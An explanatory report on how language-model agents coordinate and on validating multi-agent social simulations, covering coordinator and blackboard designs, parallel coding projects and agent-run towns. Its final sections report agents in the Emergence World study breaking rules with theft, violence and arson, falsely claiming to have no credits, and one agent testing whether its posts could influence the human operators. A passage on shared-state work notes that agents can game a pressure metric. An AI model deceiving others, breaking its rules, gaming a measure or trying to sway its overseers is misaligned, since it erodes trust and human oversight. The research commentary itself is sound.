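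A coordinator that doesn't know which helper has the right file may well ask the wrong one. A request posted on a blackboard reaches every helper, and in one published example three of the eight replied. The blackboard version cost 1.8 times as much per question as the coordinator version. Testing a coordinator that sends every question to all the helpers would show whether volunteering matters or whether asking more helpers is enough.

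In this blackboard system, the helpers write their replies on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they work independently and do not influence one another. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which agents read the whole board and write back to it, but a language model chooses which agents act. Both designs therefore keep some central coordination.

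A shared task list can be closer to central coordination or to self-organization, depending on who writes it. If a planner writes every entry, agents that pick their own tasks are still carrying out the planner's design. If agents add entries whenever they notice something that needs doing, nobody has to plan the whole project. In a code repository, agents can find tasks in the work itself instead of on a list, for example when one agent's change makes a test fail and another agent sees the failure and repairs the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts both task queues and repositories as stigmergy, but a queue that a planner fills is more like a manager's assignments.

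### Scheduling meetings by pressure

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) removes the coordinating agent and reports a very large advantage. The task is to fit meetings into rooms over five days without double-booking anyone. An easy problem has 3 rooms and 20 meetings, 14 of them already scheduled. A medium problem has 5 rooms and 40 meetings, with 20 already scheduled, and a hard one has 5 rooms and 60 meetings, with 18 already scheduled.

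The program divides the week into 20 two-hour blocks and calculates a "pressure", which is higher the worse the timetable is:

$$P = \text{gaps} + 2 \cdot \text{overlaps} + 0.5 \cdot \text{variance} + 1.5 \cdot \text{unscheduled}$$

Gaps are the share of empty slots, overlaps are the number of double-bookings, and variance measures how unevenly the meetings use the rooms. The last term, the share of meetings not yet scheduled, counts only towards the total, so a single block's pressure is the sum of the other three. If a quarter of a block's slots are empty, one person is double-booked and the rooms are used evenly, its pressure is 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. Moving one of the clashing meetings to a free hour in the same block lowers it to 0.25.

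Each step of the program has four phases:

1. Every block has a fitness score that records recent success. The program multiplies it by $e^{-\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ greater than zero, so that the score fades unless new improvements renew it.
2. Agents propose changes to blocks with high pressure. An agent sees the block's current timetable, the rooms and the unplaced meetings that could fit, but not the other blocks or what other agents are proposing.
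3. The program tries out each proposal on a copy of the timetable and rejects it if the pressure doesn't fall.
4. It applies the best proposals, raises the fitness of the blocks that changed and leaves those blocks alone for a short time.

The decay in the first phase serves the same purpose as evaporation in an ant trail. Without it, a block that improved early on would keep its high fitness and look finished, even if a better arrangement existed.

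Rodriguez also proves that local improvements can add up. Suppose a change lowers the pressure of its own block by $\delta$ and raises that of each of the other $n-1$ blocks by at most $\varepsilon$. The total then falls by at least

$$\delta - (n-1)\,\varepsilon$$

With 20 blocks, a change that lowers its own block's pressure by 0.5 is certain to lower the total pressure if it raises the pressure of each other block by no more than 0.02, because 19 × 0.02 = 0.38. If the limit is 0.03 per block, the other blocks' pressure could rise by 0.57 in all, so the total could increase. If every change lowers the total by at least some fixed amount, the total must stop falling after a limited number of steps, since it can't go below zero.

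In the scheduling task, $\varepsilon$ is zero because each block's pressure depends only on that block. This is partly because the pressure calculation excludes unplaced meetings. The proof therefore guarantees that every block will reach a low pressure, but not that the timetable will be complete.

Rodriguez ran 1,350 trials, 270 for each of five strategies. A trial counted as solved if every meeting had a place and nobody was double-booked within 50 steps. In the "conversation" strategy, one agent picks a block, a second proposes a change and a third criticises it. In the "hierarchical" strategy, an agent always works on the block with the highest pressure. These are the percentages solved:

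| Strategy | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure field | 86.7 | 43.3 | 15.6 | 48.5 |
| Conversation | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Hierarchical | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Two simpler strategies, which worked through the blocks in a fixed or random order and applied changes without testing whether they helped, each solved one trial in 270.

### What the trials compared

The 1.5 percent result is weak evidence about coordinators, because the hierarchical strategy had no workers to coordinate. A single agent chose the worst block, proposed one change and applied it if the pressure fell. If the program rejected the change, the same block was still the worst, so the agent chose it again. The agent made no successful change in two-thirds of the trials, and the program rejected 98.7 percent of its proposals overall. A rule to try a different block after a rejection might have prevented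 most of these failures. Rodriguez also blames the overhead of planning and delegation, but this agent did not delegate anything.

The pressure field's advantage doesn't seem to come from agents influencing one another either. On easy problems, a single agent, with no other agents' changes to respond to, solved 25 of 30 trials. Two agents solved 28 and four solved 25.

The trials also did not establish that decay helps. Two agents solved 29 of 30 easy problems with decay and 26 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). The agents still solved 27 when Rodriguez switched off decay, the rest period after a change, and the examples of earlier successes all at once.

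That leaves a search procedure that works on several blocks at once and keeps only the changes that help. The pressure field also used more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), averaging about 617,000 per trial, compared with 161,000 for conversation and 38,000 for the hierarchical strategy. Per solved problem, it used 12 percent fewer tokens than conversation. But it used 16 times as many per trial as the hierarchical strategy, so the hierarchical agent could have made many more attempts with the same number of tokens.

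The problems were also less demanding than the solve rates suggest. Even if every meeting lasted the maximum of two hours, the meetings would fill only a third of the available room time in the easy problems and 60 percent in the hard ones. The language models probably caused part of the difficulty. They had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which was tiny even by the standards of early 2026. Every trial began with the smallest model and moved to a larger one only after 21 steps without progress, so an agent that never made progress spent 42 of its 50 steps on the two smallest models.

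Rodriguez expects stronger models to raise all the solve rates without changing the ranking, but did not test this. The study's more useful lesson is that a program can take over much of a coordinator's work when the task lets it test small changes separately and with little computation. The program can then find the places that need attention and check the changes that come back. Someone still has to write the pressure formula, which defines the goal.

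### Teams on six kinds of task

Coordinators did better in a broader comparison, but only on some tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried to give each arrangement the same computing budget. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how far above or below it each of these two teams scored.

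| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, is a chain of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see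 the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. A lower success rate doesn't guarantee that they will help, though. Single agents were also below that mark on web research and command-line tasks, where a centralised team did no better or did worse. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. The models date from 2025, and as single agents improve, they will pass the 45 percent mark on more tasks.

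The study's error-amplification figures are weaker evidence for having someone check the work than they seem. Independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The teams' rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

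A "decentralised" team did slightly better than the centralised one on web research (+9 percent) and office tasks (+6 percent). Its agents debated in rounds and messaged all the others, so these results don't show what agents can do through a shared state alone.

### Compilers, browsers and databases

Large programming projects are a more practical test of working through a shared state, because the agents can all read and change the same code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They had no orchestrator, and each agent usually picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. It claimed the task by adding a small text file with the task's name to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same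 task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with everyone else's changes and deleted the file.

In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the team produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the work and was generally impressed.

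The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from, but the Linux kernel was one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini responded with a new test program rather than a manager. The program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, so the agents could again work on different bugs in different files. Progress had depended on whether the work came in separate pieces, since the kind of agents and their way of claiming tasks had not changed.

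Carlini also did some of a coordinator's work himself, by writing the tests and giving certain agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or keeping the documentation up to date. The project had no version with an orchestrator, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried a team of equal agents with no coordinator, and it failed. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post, Lin describes agents that used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but some held the lock too long or didn't release it, and 20 agents got through only about as much work as two or three would. A version without locks reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

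The locks may partly explain why Cursor's agents differed from Carlini's. Each of Carlini's agents created a separate file for its own task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. Carlini's agents also had many tests they could use to decide what to do next, and a newer model than Cursor was using at the time.

Cursor tried several other designs before settling on a tree of planners, which Lin describes in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can pass parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker takes a task, completes it in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with one another. With this system, the agents wrote most of a web browser in a week.

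Too much central control also slowed the work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for an "integrator" agent to check and merge their changes, so the team removed that agent. A rule that every change had to be free of errors stopped work over single typos. The final system allows a small, steady number of errors and leaves them for other agents to fix.

Planners didn't prevent workers from making conflicting changes, either. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compared an older and a newer version of the system, both with planners, on rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. In runs with Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Planners in the old version had duplicated one another's work, and the code ended up with three separate SQL packages.

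Several of the improvements worked through the shared state. Planners in the new version record their design decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision links to it. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Agents also maintain a "Field Guide", a folder of notes that Lin presents as a form of stigmergy. Every new agent receives the folder's index at the start. Cursor made these changes together, so the conflict figures don't show how much each contributed. They do show that assigning work through a planner and keeping the shared state in good order solve different problems.

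### Which tasks suit which design

A single agent is usually best for a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one. A coordinator helps when a task splits into a few large parts and someone has to combine them or make decisions that affect all of them, as in financial analysis or database design. A shared state without a coordinator works best when a task splits into many small pieces, each with a quick, reliable test. A blackboard has an advantage when the coordinator can't identify which agents have the relevant information.

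The ability of the agents matters too. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of organising agents across 25,000 tasks and eight models. The best results came from fixing the order in which agents acted and letting them choose their own roles, which scored 14 percent higher than central coordination and 44 percent higher than full autonomy. Models below a certain level of ability did better with a rigid structure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Rodriguez's tiny models, because in the pressure field the program tested every change and the agents had little to decide except the change itself.

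Larger groups need more help to coordinate. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, gave each agent part of the information needed for an answer and let it communicate only with its neighbours. With 64 agents, groups whose agents had all been trained in a common local rule succeeded 58 percent of the time. Groups that followed fixed rules or simply exchanged information succeeded about 15 percent of the time, and extra rounds of interaction did not close the gap. Having a coordinator doesn't stop teams from becoming less efficient as they grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents developing applications, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more.

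Whether a simulation should include a coordinator depends on the research question, not on these differences. A study of how fishers behave without a manager should leave the manager out, even if the fishers empty the lake.

### Finding the source of a fault

If the lake is almost empty after a week of orchestrated fishing, an investigator can start with the lead agent's plan and the fishers' reports to find out whether the quotas were too high or someone exceeded one. An orchestrator's messages also summarise progress at each stage, which is why *InconLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in such systems, uses them. Anyone who needs to intervene can stop the lead agent, and no new assignments will go out. But a mistake in the lead agent's plan can mislead every worker at once.

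The simulated lake may end up empty even if every catch follows the rules. Each catch affects later ones by reducing the stock, so to explain why the lake emptied, an investigator needs a record of what each fisher observed before acting, and may have to rerun the simulation with one catch changed.

A team that must finish a task through a shared state has the same problem. Several agents may have improved the same part of a timetable or program, with none responsible for it. Rodriguez recommends logging who proposed each change, the pressure at the time and the test result. Even a complete log can leave the cause unclear if every change passed its test but together they made the whole inconsistent. Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. For example, if the pressure formula penalises complicated functions, they can split the code into so many small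 functions that nobody can follow it.

The test therefore becomes the main point of control, and people may trust it too much. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' software, worries that programmers will see the tests pass and release code that nobody has checked.

At Cursor's scale, faults are hard to trace even with a tree of planners. A planner isn't told which worker picks up a task, and the newest system makes up to about 1,000 changes a second, too many for anyone to read. Lin's team logged every message, action and command with a timestamp, and used Cursor's own AI tools to search the logs for patterns. A record of assignments alone would also miss any influence that passes through shared storage. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, for example, pairs influenced each other this way although no assignment connected them.

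## How can one tell whether a pattern is emergent and whether it would hold among people?

When Dewberry Hollow goes through several waves of infection, an experimenter might claim that the residents caused the waves by reacting to newspaper reports of one another's infections, and that a real town would behave similarly. Either claim can be true without the other. The residents' reactions could cause the waves even if GPT-3.5 reacts to case counts far more strongly than people do, and a simulation could match real case numbers only because its author chose an infection rate that fitted them. Experimenters can check the first claim using the simulation alone, but they need data from people to check the second.

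### Five tests for emergence

The easiest test is to replace the language model with agents that choose at random, at the same average rate as the originals. If the pattern remains, it comes from the environment's rules or from the way the program calculates its results, as Okun's law did in EconAgent. In Dewberry Hollow, residents who stay at home on random days should produce a single bell-shaped curve of infections. If they produced several waves, the waves would come from the disease code. If the pattern disappears, the agents' decisions matter, but the agents may still not be influencing one another.

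To test for influence, the experimenter can give each agent a private copy of the state without changing the prompt or the possible actions, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did with their private store. Suppose five fishers empty GovSim's 100-ton lake. Each fisher then gets a separate 20-ton lake that follows the same rule, so each can still sustainably catch 10 tons a month. If they empty these lakes too, sharing didn't cause the collapse, and the fishers probably couldn't work out how much to take. If the private lakes survive, the collapse depended on sharing. This test is especially important when all the agents run on one language model, because copies of a model can act alike without contact.

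A third test keeps the observation in the prompt but cuts its connection to what the other agents are doing. If the newspaper printed 1 percent every day and the town still had several waves, residents could not be creating them by reacting to the count. The experimenter could also print the figures from another run, which rise and fall realistically. Residents would then become cautious when the other run's figures rose. Infections might still come in waves, but the waves would follow the printed figures instead of the town's own cases. Printing the figures in shuffled order would also remove the gradual rise and fall.

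Changing the language model shows how general a pattern is, but it's a poor test of whether the pattern is emergent. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in every run and those running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never did, yet the GPT-6 Astra agents did influence each other. If a pattern appears with models from several companies, a quirk of one model can't explain it, but a tendency the models share still might, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

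Finally, the experimenter needs many runs with different seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random draws. The runs are what count, not the agents or the days, because everyone in a run shares one history. If a pattern appears in all $n$ runs, the true share of runs without it could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

That is 95 percent after one run, 45 percent after five, 14 percent after twenty and 6 percent after fifty.

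### Changing one word

A pattern that passes these tests can still depend on how the experimenter worded the prompt. Williams and Hosseinichimeh tested this in Dewberry Hollow by changing one element of the full-feedback version at a time. They ran each version five times, with 100 residents and up to 50 days per run. The table shows how each change affected the share of residents who went out, after allowing for the number of new cases.

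| Change | Effect on the share going out |
|---|---|
| A resident "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | −1.5 points, not significant |
| A resident "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" about it | −10 points |
| A resident goes to work despite having "enough savings" | +9 points |
| All residents have female names | 0 points, not significant |
| Half the residents are called Jose and half Maria | −2 points, not significant |

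Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected "learns" to make residents more careful, because it suggests that the danger is new. They had also expected savings to keep residents at home, but the opposite happened. They suggest that ChatGPT assumed that people who work without needing the money enjoy their jobs. The wording encourages that reading because it describes the resident as going to work "even though" there is no financial need, which changes the resident's attitude to work as well as their finances. Saying only that the resident could afford a month at home would have been a cleaner test.

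In every version, fewer residents went out as cases rose, so the feedback persisted despite the changes. But a difference of ten percentage points in how many go out can determine whether the outbreak grows or shrinks. The original $R_0$ of 3 assumes that everybody goes out every day. If 38 percent go out, whether or not they are ill, one case causes $3 \times 0.38 = 1.14$ others and the outbreak grows. If 28 percent go out, one case causes 0.84 others and the outbreak shrinks.

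The significance levels are less reliable than they look because the regression treated daily figures as independent, although one day's infections largely determine the next day's. Each comparison used between 316 and 383 of these figures, from about ten runs. The result for "is aware of" also covers only one pair of very close synonyms and one version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that rewording is generally harmless.

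### Agents that recognise the experiment

A language model may also produce a familiar pattern because it has read about it, which researchers call contamination or data leakage. In 2025, researchers disputed whether this explained results from the naming game. In this game, agents meet in pairs, each picks a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had reported that groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions in the game without anyone imposing them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models recognise the structure of the game and reproduce conventions from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues agreed that contamination is a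 serious problem in this kind of research, but denied that it explains their results.

A naming convention can be partly emergent and partly a product of training data. A model may have learned from its training data that groups playing the naming game usually agree on a name, and this could make each agent quicker to copy its partners. But if several names are equally attractive, the training data can't determine which one a particular group will choose. When groups of the same model settle on different names, the cause must therefore be each group's history. A shared preference among the agents is enough to explain every group settling on the same name.

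The objection is also about what one can learn by observation, but an experimenter can intervene. For example, the experimenter can have each agent play against recorded moves from many different groups instead of live partners. The agents should still converge if they are only reciting a convention, but not if they create one through interaction.

Invented names, like those in Dewberry Hollow, give limited protection because the rest of the prompt still resembles many accounts of early 2020. A better precaution is to change a rule so that the textbook answer is wrong. If the fish in a lake tripled each month instead of doubling, fishers who understood the lake would take more, but those repeating a familiar lesson about restraint might not.

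### Why a believable simulation can be wrong

None of this shows whether people would behave like the agents. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had tried to find out. They searched a large publication database in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents.

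Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the simulation seemed right, and 22 used such judgements as their main evidence. The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers, or another language model. In the Smallville study, for example, online workers assessed how believable the residents were. Most of the studies also reported only one run.

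Plausibility is weak evidence partly because language models are especially good at producing plausible text. Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which untrained people struggled to tell model-generated text from human writing, while computer analysis found clear differences. The models' replies were longer, more polite and more articulate. A language model used as a judge may also favour text like its own.

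A more basic problem is that researchers often check something other than what they want to learn. If a study asks whether a social media feed makes rumours spread faster, the researchers need to know whether agents share posts as often as people do and respond as people do to seeing a rumour repeatedly. Checking that the agents' posts are realistic doesn't help to answer that question. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask for a check that matches the model's purpose, uses data from people, and holds over several runs.

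Another weakness of comparing a simulation with a well-known social pattern is that the pattern is probably in the training data. The review includes the Dewberry Hollow study among studies that make this comparison, because Williams and colleagues pointed out that their simulated residents behaved similarly to people during COVID-19.

Cost explains some of these gaps. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents costs $5 per run on OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025, so exploring two settings with 1,000 runs would cost $5,000. (They put the same exploration with the larger GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars, but their own price of $100 per run gives $100,000.) These prices can discourage researchers from exploring many settings, but they don't explain why anyone would run a single setting only once.

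Larooij and Törnberg conclude that generative models fall between two accepted kinds of simulation. Schelling's board is so simple that anyone can see why the counters separate, and people can trust a detailed traffic model if it matches real traffic. A generative model often has neither advantage. This describes many of the studies fairly, but experimenters can learn more than it suggests from a model they don't fully understand. Nobody can trace why GPT-6 Astra agents look at a data store a second time, but deleting one clause from the prompt showed that their coordination depended on that second look.

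Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed ranking the evidence for generative agent-based models by strength. Agreement with established social theory ranks near the bottom. Results that survive changes to the set-up, such as rewording, count for more, and the best evidence is a correct prediction of new data from people in a similar situation. New data also avoids contamination, because the model can't have read unpublished results. The strength of evidence a study needs depends on its use. A researcher looking for ideas can accept weaker evidence than a government choosing a vaccination policy.

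### The case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more hopeful case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, some months before the review appeared. They accept that language models give answers that vary too little, misrepresent some social groups and agree too readily with the user. They also accept that a model may reach a humanlike answer by a process unlike human thought, and may fail in situations researchers have not yet studied. They consider all five problems tractable, and suggest, for instance, giving the model long interviews with real people instead of a line about age and ethnicity.

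In some studies, language models have predicted people's responses well. Across 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in the average effects, after a correction for measurement error. Another project used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

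Language models also sometimes fail to reproduce human behaviour. In one game, two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17.

The successes concern simulations of people who answer questions alone, the use that Anthis and colleagues set out to defend. They are much weaker evidence about populations that interact, because feedback can turn a tiny error about individuals into a large error about the group. In a very large version of the office where people choose between green and blue shirts, suppose the majority force $\beta$ is 0.95 for the real workers and 1.05 for their simulated counterparts. When 55 percent of their colleagues wear green, the real workers choose green 54.7 percent of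 the time and the simulated ones 55.2 percent. Few surveys could detect that difference. But over many days the real office returns to an even split, while the simulated office settles at a majority of more than two to one.

A model of a population needs to be checked at the population level, even if each agent is an excellent copy of a person. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious use in pilot studies and exploration. Larooij and Törnberg likewise see the most promise in early work on a theory, so the two groups agree more about present use than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether better methods will soon justify wider use.

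### Chirper.ai and Mastodon

Social media offer a rare chance to compare a whole population of agents with a population of people. On Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, every account belongs to a language-model agent. A person writes a short description of the agent, and the agent then posts, comments and follows other accounts on its own. In *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) compared about 7.8 million posts and comments from Chirper.ai with 16 million posts from Mastodon, a network used mainly by people.

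Automatic detectors could hardly tell posts by Chirper.ai's agents from human ones. The best scored below 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the agents behaved considerably differently from people. About 31 percent of their posts and comments mentioned another account, compared with about 3 percent on Mastodon. On average, 42 percent of an agent's posts disclosed personal information, compared with 23 percent of a person's. A researcher who judged by the text alone could have taken Chirper.ai for a good model of a human network and been wrong about who addresses whom.

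Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 of the agents' mentions, all of accounts missing from their data, and found that 99.83 percent of those accounts did not exist. Their summary applies this figure to all mentions, which overstates the problem because the check excluded mentions of accounts that were in the data. The difference in how often Chirper.ai and Mastodon posts mention others may partly reflect the kinds of posts compared. Four-fifths of the Chirper.ai items were comments, where mentioning someone is natural, while the Mastodon posts came from a public timeline that may contain fewer replies.

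In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai over roughly a year to find out whether agents influence one another. Connected agents posted similar things, apparently both because agents followed accounts that already resembled them and because they became more alike after connecting. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, and the similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold in a year. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents that had started without a written backstory, so backstories can't explain the growth in that group.

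That is good evidence that agents changed, but weaker evidence that neighbours influenced each other. Agents could also see lists of trending posts, and if the whole site drifted towards the same few topics, connected agents would become more alike even without influencing each other. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same months would separate neighbours' influence from site-wide drift. The platform also used several language models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), so changes in the models could have affected what many agents wrote.

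Agent networks resemble human ones on some measures but not others. Hashemi and Macy found that a few agents had very many connections and that agents followed each other back about as often as people do. But unusually many agents had between 10 and 25 connections, and the network didn't clearly have the short paths and tight local groups typical of human networks. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent's contacts were rarely connected to one another. These differences might be acceptable in a study of celebrities, but they would be a serious problem in a study of rumours in groups of friends.

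*Social Simulacra in the Wild* reports the same kind of mismatch in more recent data. It compares five communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with matching communities on Reddit. Inequality in posting was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit, on a scale from 0 (everybody posts equally often) to 1 (one account writes everything). About a third of the Moltbook authors were active in more than one of the communities, compared with 0.5 percent on Reddit. Conclusions about human communities drawn from Moltbook would therefore be unsafe if they depend on who takes part.

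### Five towns, five sets of models

The tests for emergence are especially useful for Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a study that attracted wide attention in May 2026. It describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, all with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used all four. The agents had more than 120 tools. Some let them vote, write blog posts and send messages, and others let them punch, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

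The table shows the results after 15 days. It includes the crimes given in the company's report and the deceptions that the accompanying paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), confirmed from the simulation's records. Most of the deceptions were agents falsely claiming to have no credits left.

| Town | Agents alive | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
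| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The totals are hard to compare because some towns lasted much longer than others. Ten agents living for 15 days amount to 150 agent-days, while the Grok town had at most about 40. The Gemini and Grok towns both had roughly 4.6 crimes per agent-day. Violence alone can't explain why the Grok town died out, since the equally violent Gemini town kept all its residents. The Claude town had the most deceptions, but its rate of 0.12 per agent-day is close to the Grok town's 0.10.

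The GPT-5-mini town may have collapsed because its agents each failed individually, rather than because of how they interacted. Emergence AI reports that they didn't take the actions they needed to survive, a mistake that each of ten copies of a model could make alone. One could test this by putting each agent in a separate town. If the agents still died within a week, interaction did not cause the collapse. The same doubt applies to the Claude town, where 98 percent of 332 votes were in favour. The agents may have persuaded one another, or ten copies of Claude may have independently liked the same proposals.

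Agents that choose tools at random would provide another useful baseline. If every tool were always available, about 2.5 percent of their actions would be crimes, since three of the roughly 120 tools were criminal. In the single-model towns, the rates were 5.3 percent for Gemini, 4.6 percent for Grok, 0.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and zero for Claude. Gemini and Grok agents therefore chose crime more often than this estimate, and the other two less often. But many tools worked only in certain places, so the actual baseline would have to come from running the simulation with random agents.

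### Did the agents corrupt one another?

Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but did commit some in the mixed town, which Emergence AI takes as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from others. This is the company's boldest conclusion, and the evidence for it is three crimes in 8,168 actions. One of the two Claude agents committed all three in a single run, so they could reflect one quarrel.

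The change among Grok agents was much larger, from 4.6 percent of actions in their own town to 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of the other residents. They may be right, but the three Grok agents in the mixed town also had fewer Grok agents to fight with, and the rate for the Grok town covers only the four days it lasted. If the difference appears again in other runs, the agents' surroundings seem to have mattered, whether they learned restraint or met less provocation.

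Akkil and colleagues also note that crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and they suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint. The company's report offers a simpler explanation: the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91 percent of the crimes in the paper's breakdown, and the residents voted to remove Mira, with Mira herself casting the deciding vote. (That breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, not the 352 in the company's report.) A curve of crimes per surviving agent would show whether anyone became more restrained.

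Some agents also seem to have realised they were in an experiment. According to Emergence AI, Mira tested whether posts on the town's billboard could influence the human operators, and agents recognised that other worlds existed. Their behaviour may therefore reflect what the models had learned about similar experiments and stories, as well as what happened in the town.

The company ran each configuration "several times" and got the same general outcome each time, but it published figures for only one representative run per town. If "several" means five, a different outcome could still occur in up to 45 percent of runs. The consistent repeats make it unlikely that Claude's town survived and Grok's died purely by luck. But without figures from the other runs, readers can't tell how much the number of crimes varies, so the difference between 683 and 352 has no known margin of error.

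The study supports the claim that changing the language model, with the same rules and roles, can produce a very different town. It doesn't establish which differences came from interaction. It also can't isolate the effect of the shared state, because the agents could message each other too. Nor does it compare the agents with people. Akkil and colleagues say that they are not ranking models and that they used cheaper versions instead of each company's best. The press presented the study as a ranking anyway. Angelo (2026) wrote in Fortune that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days, in an article titled *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.
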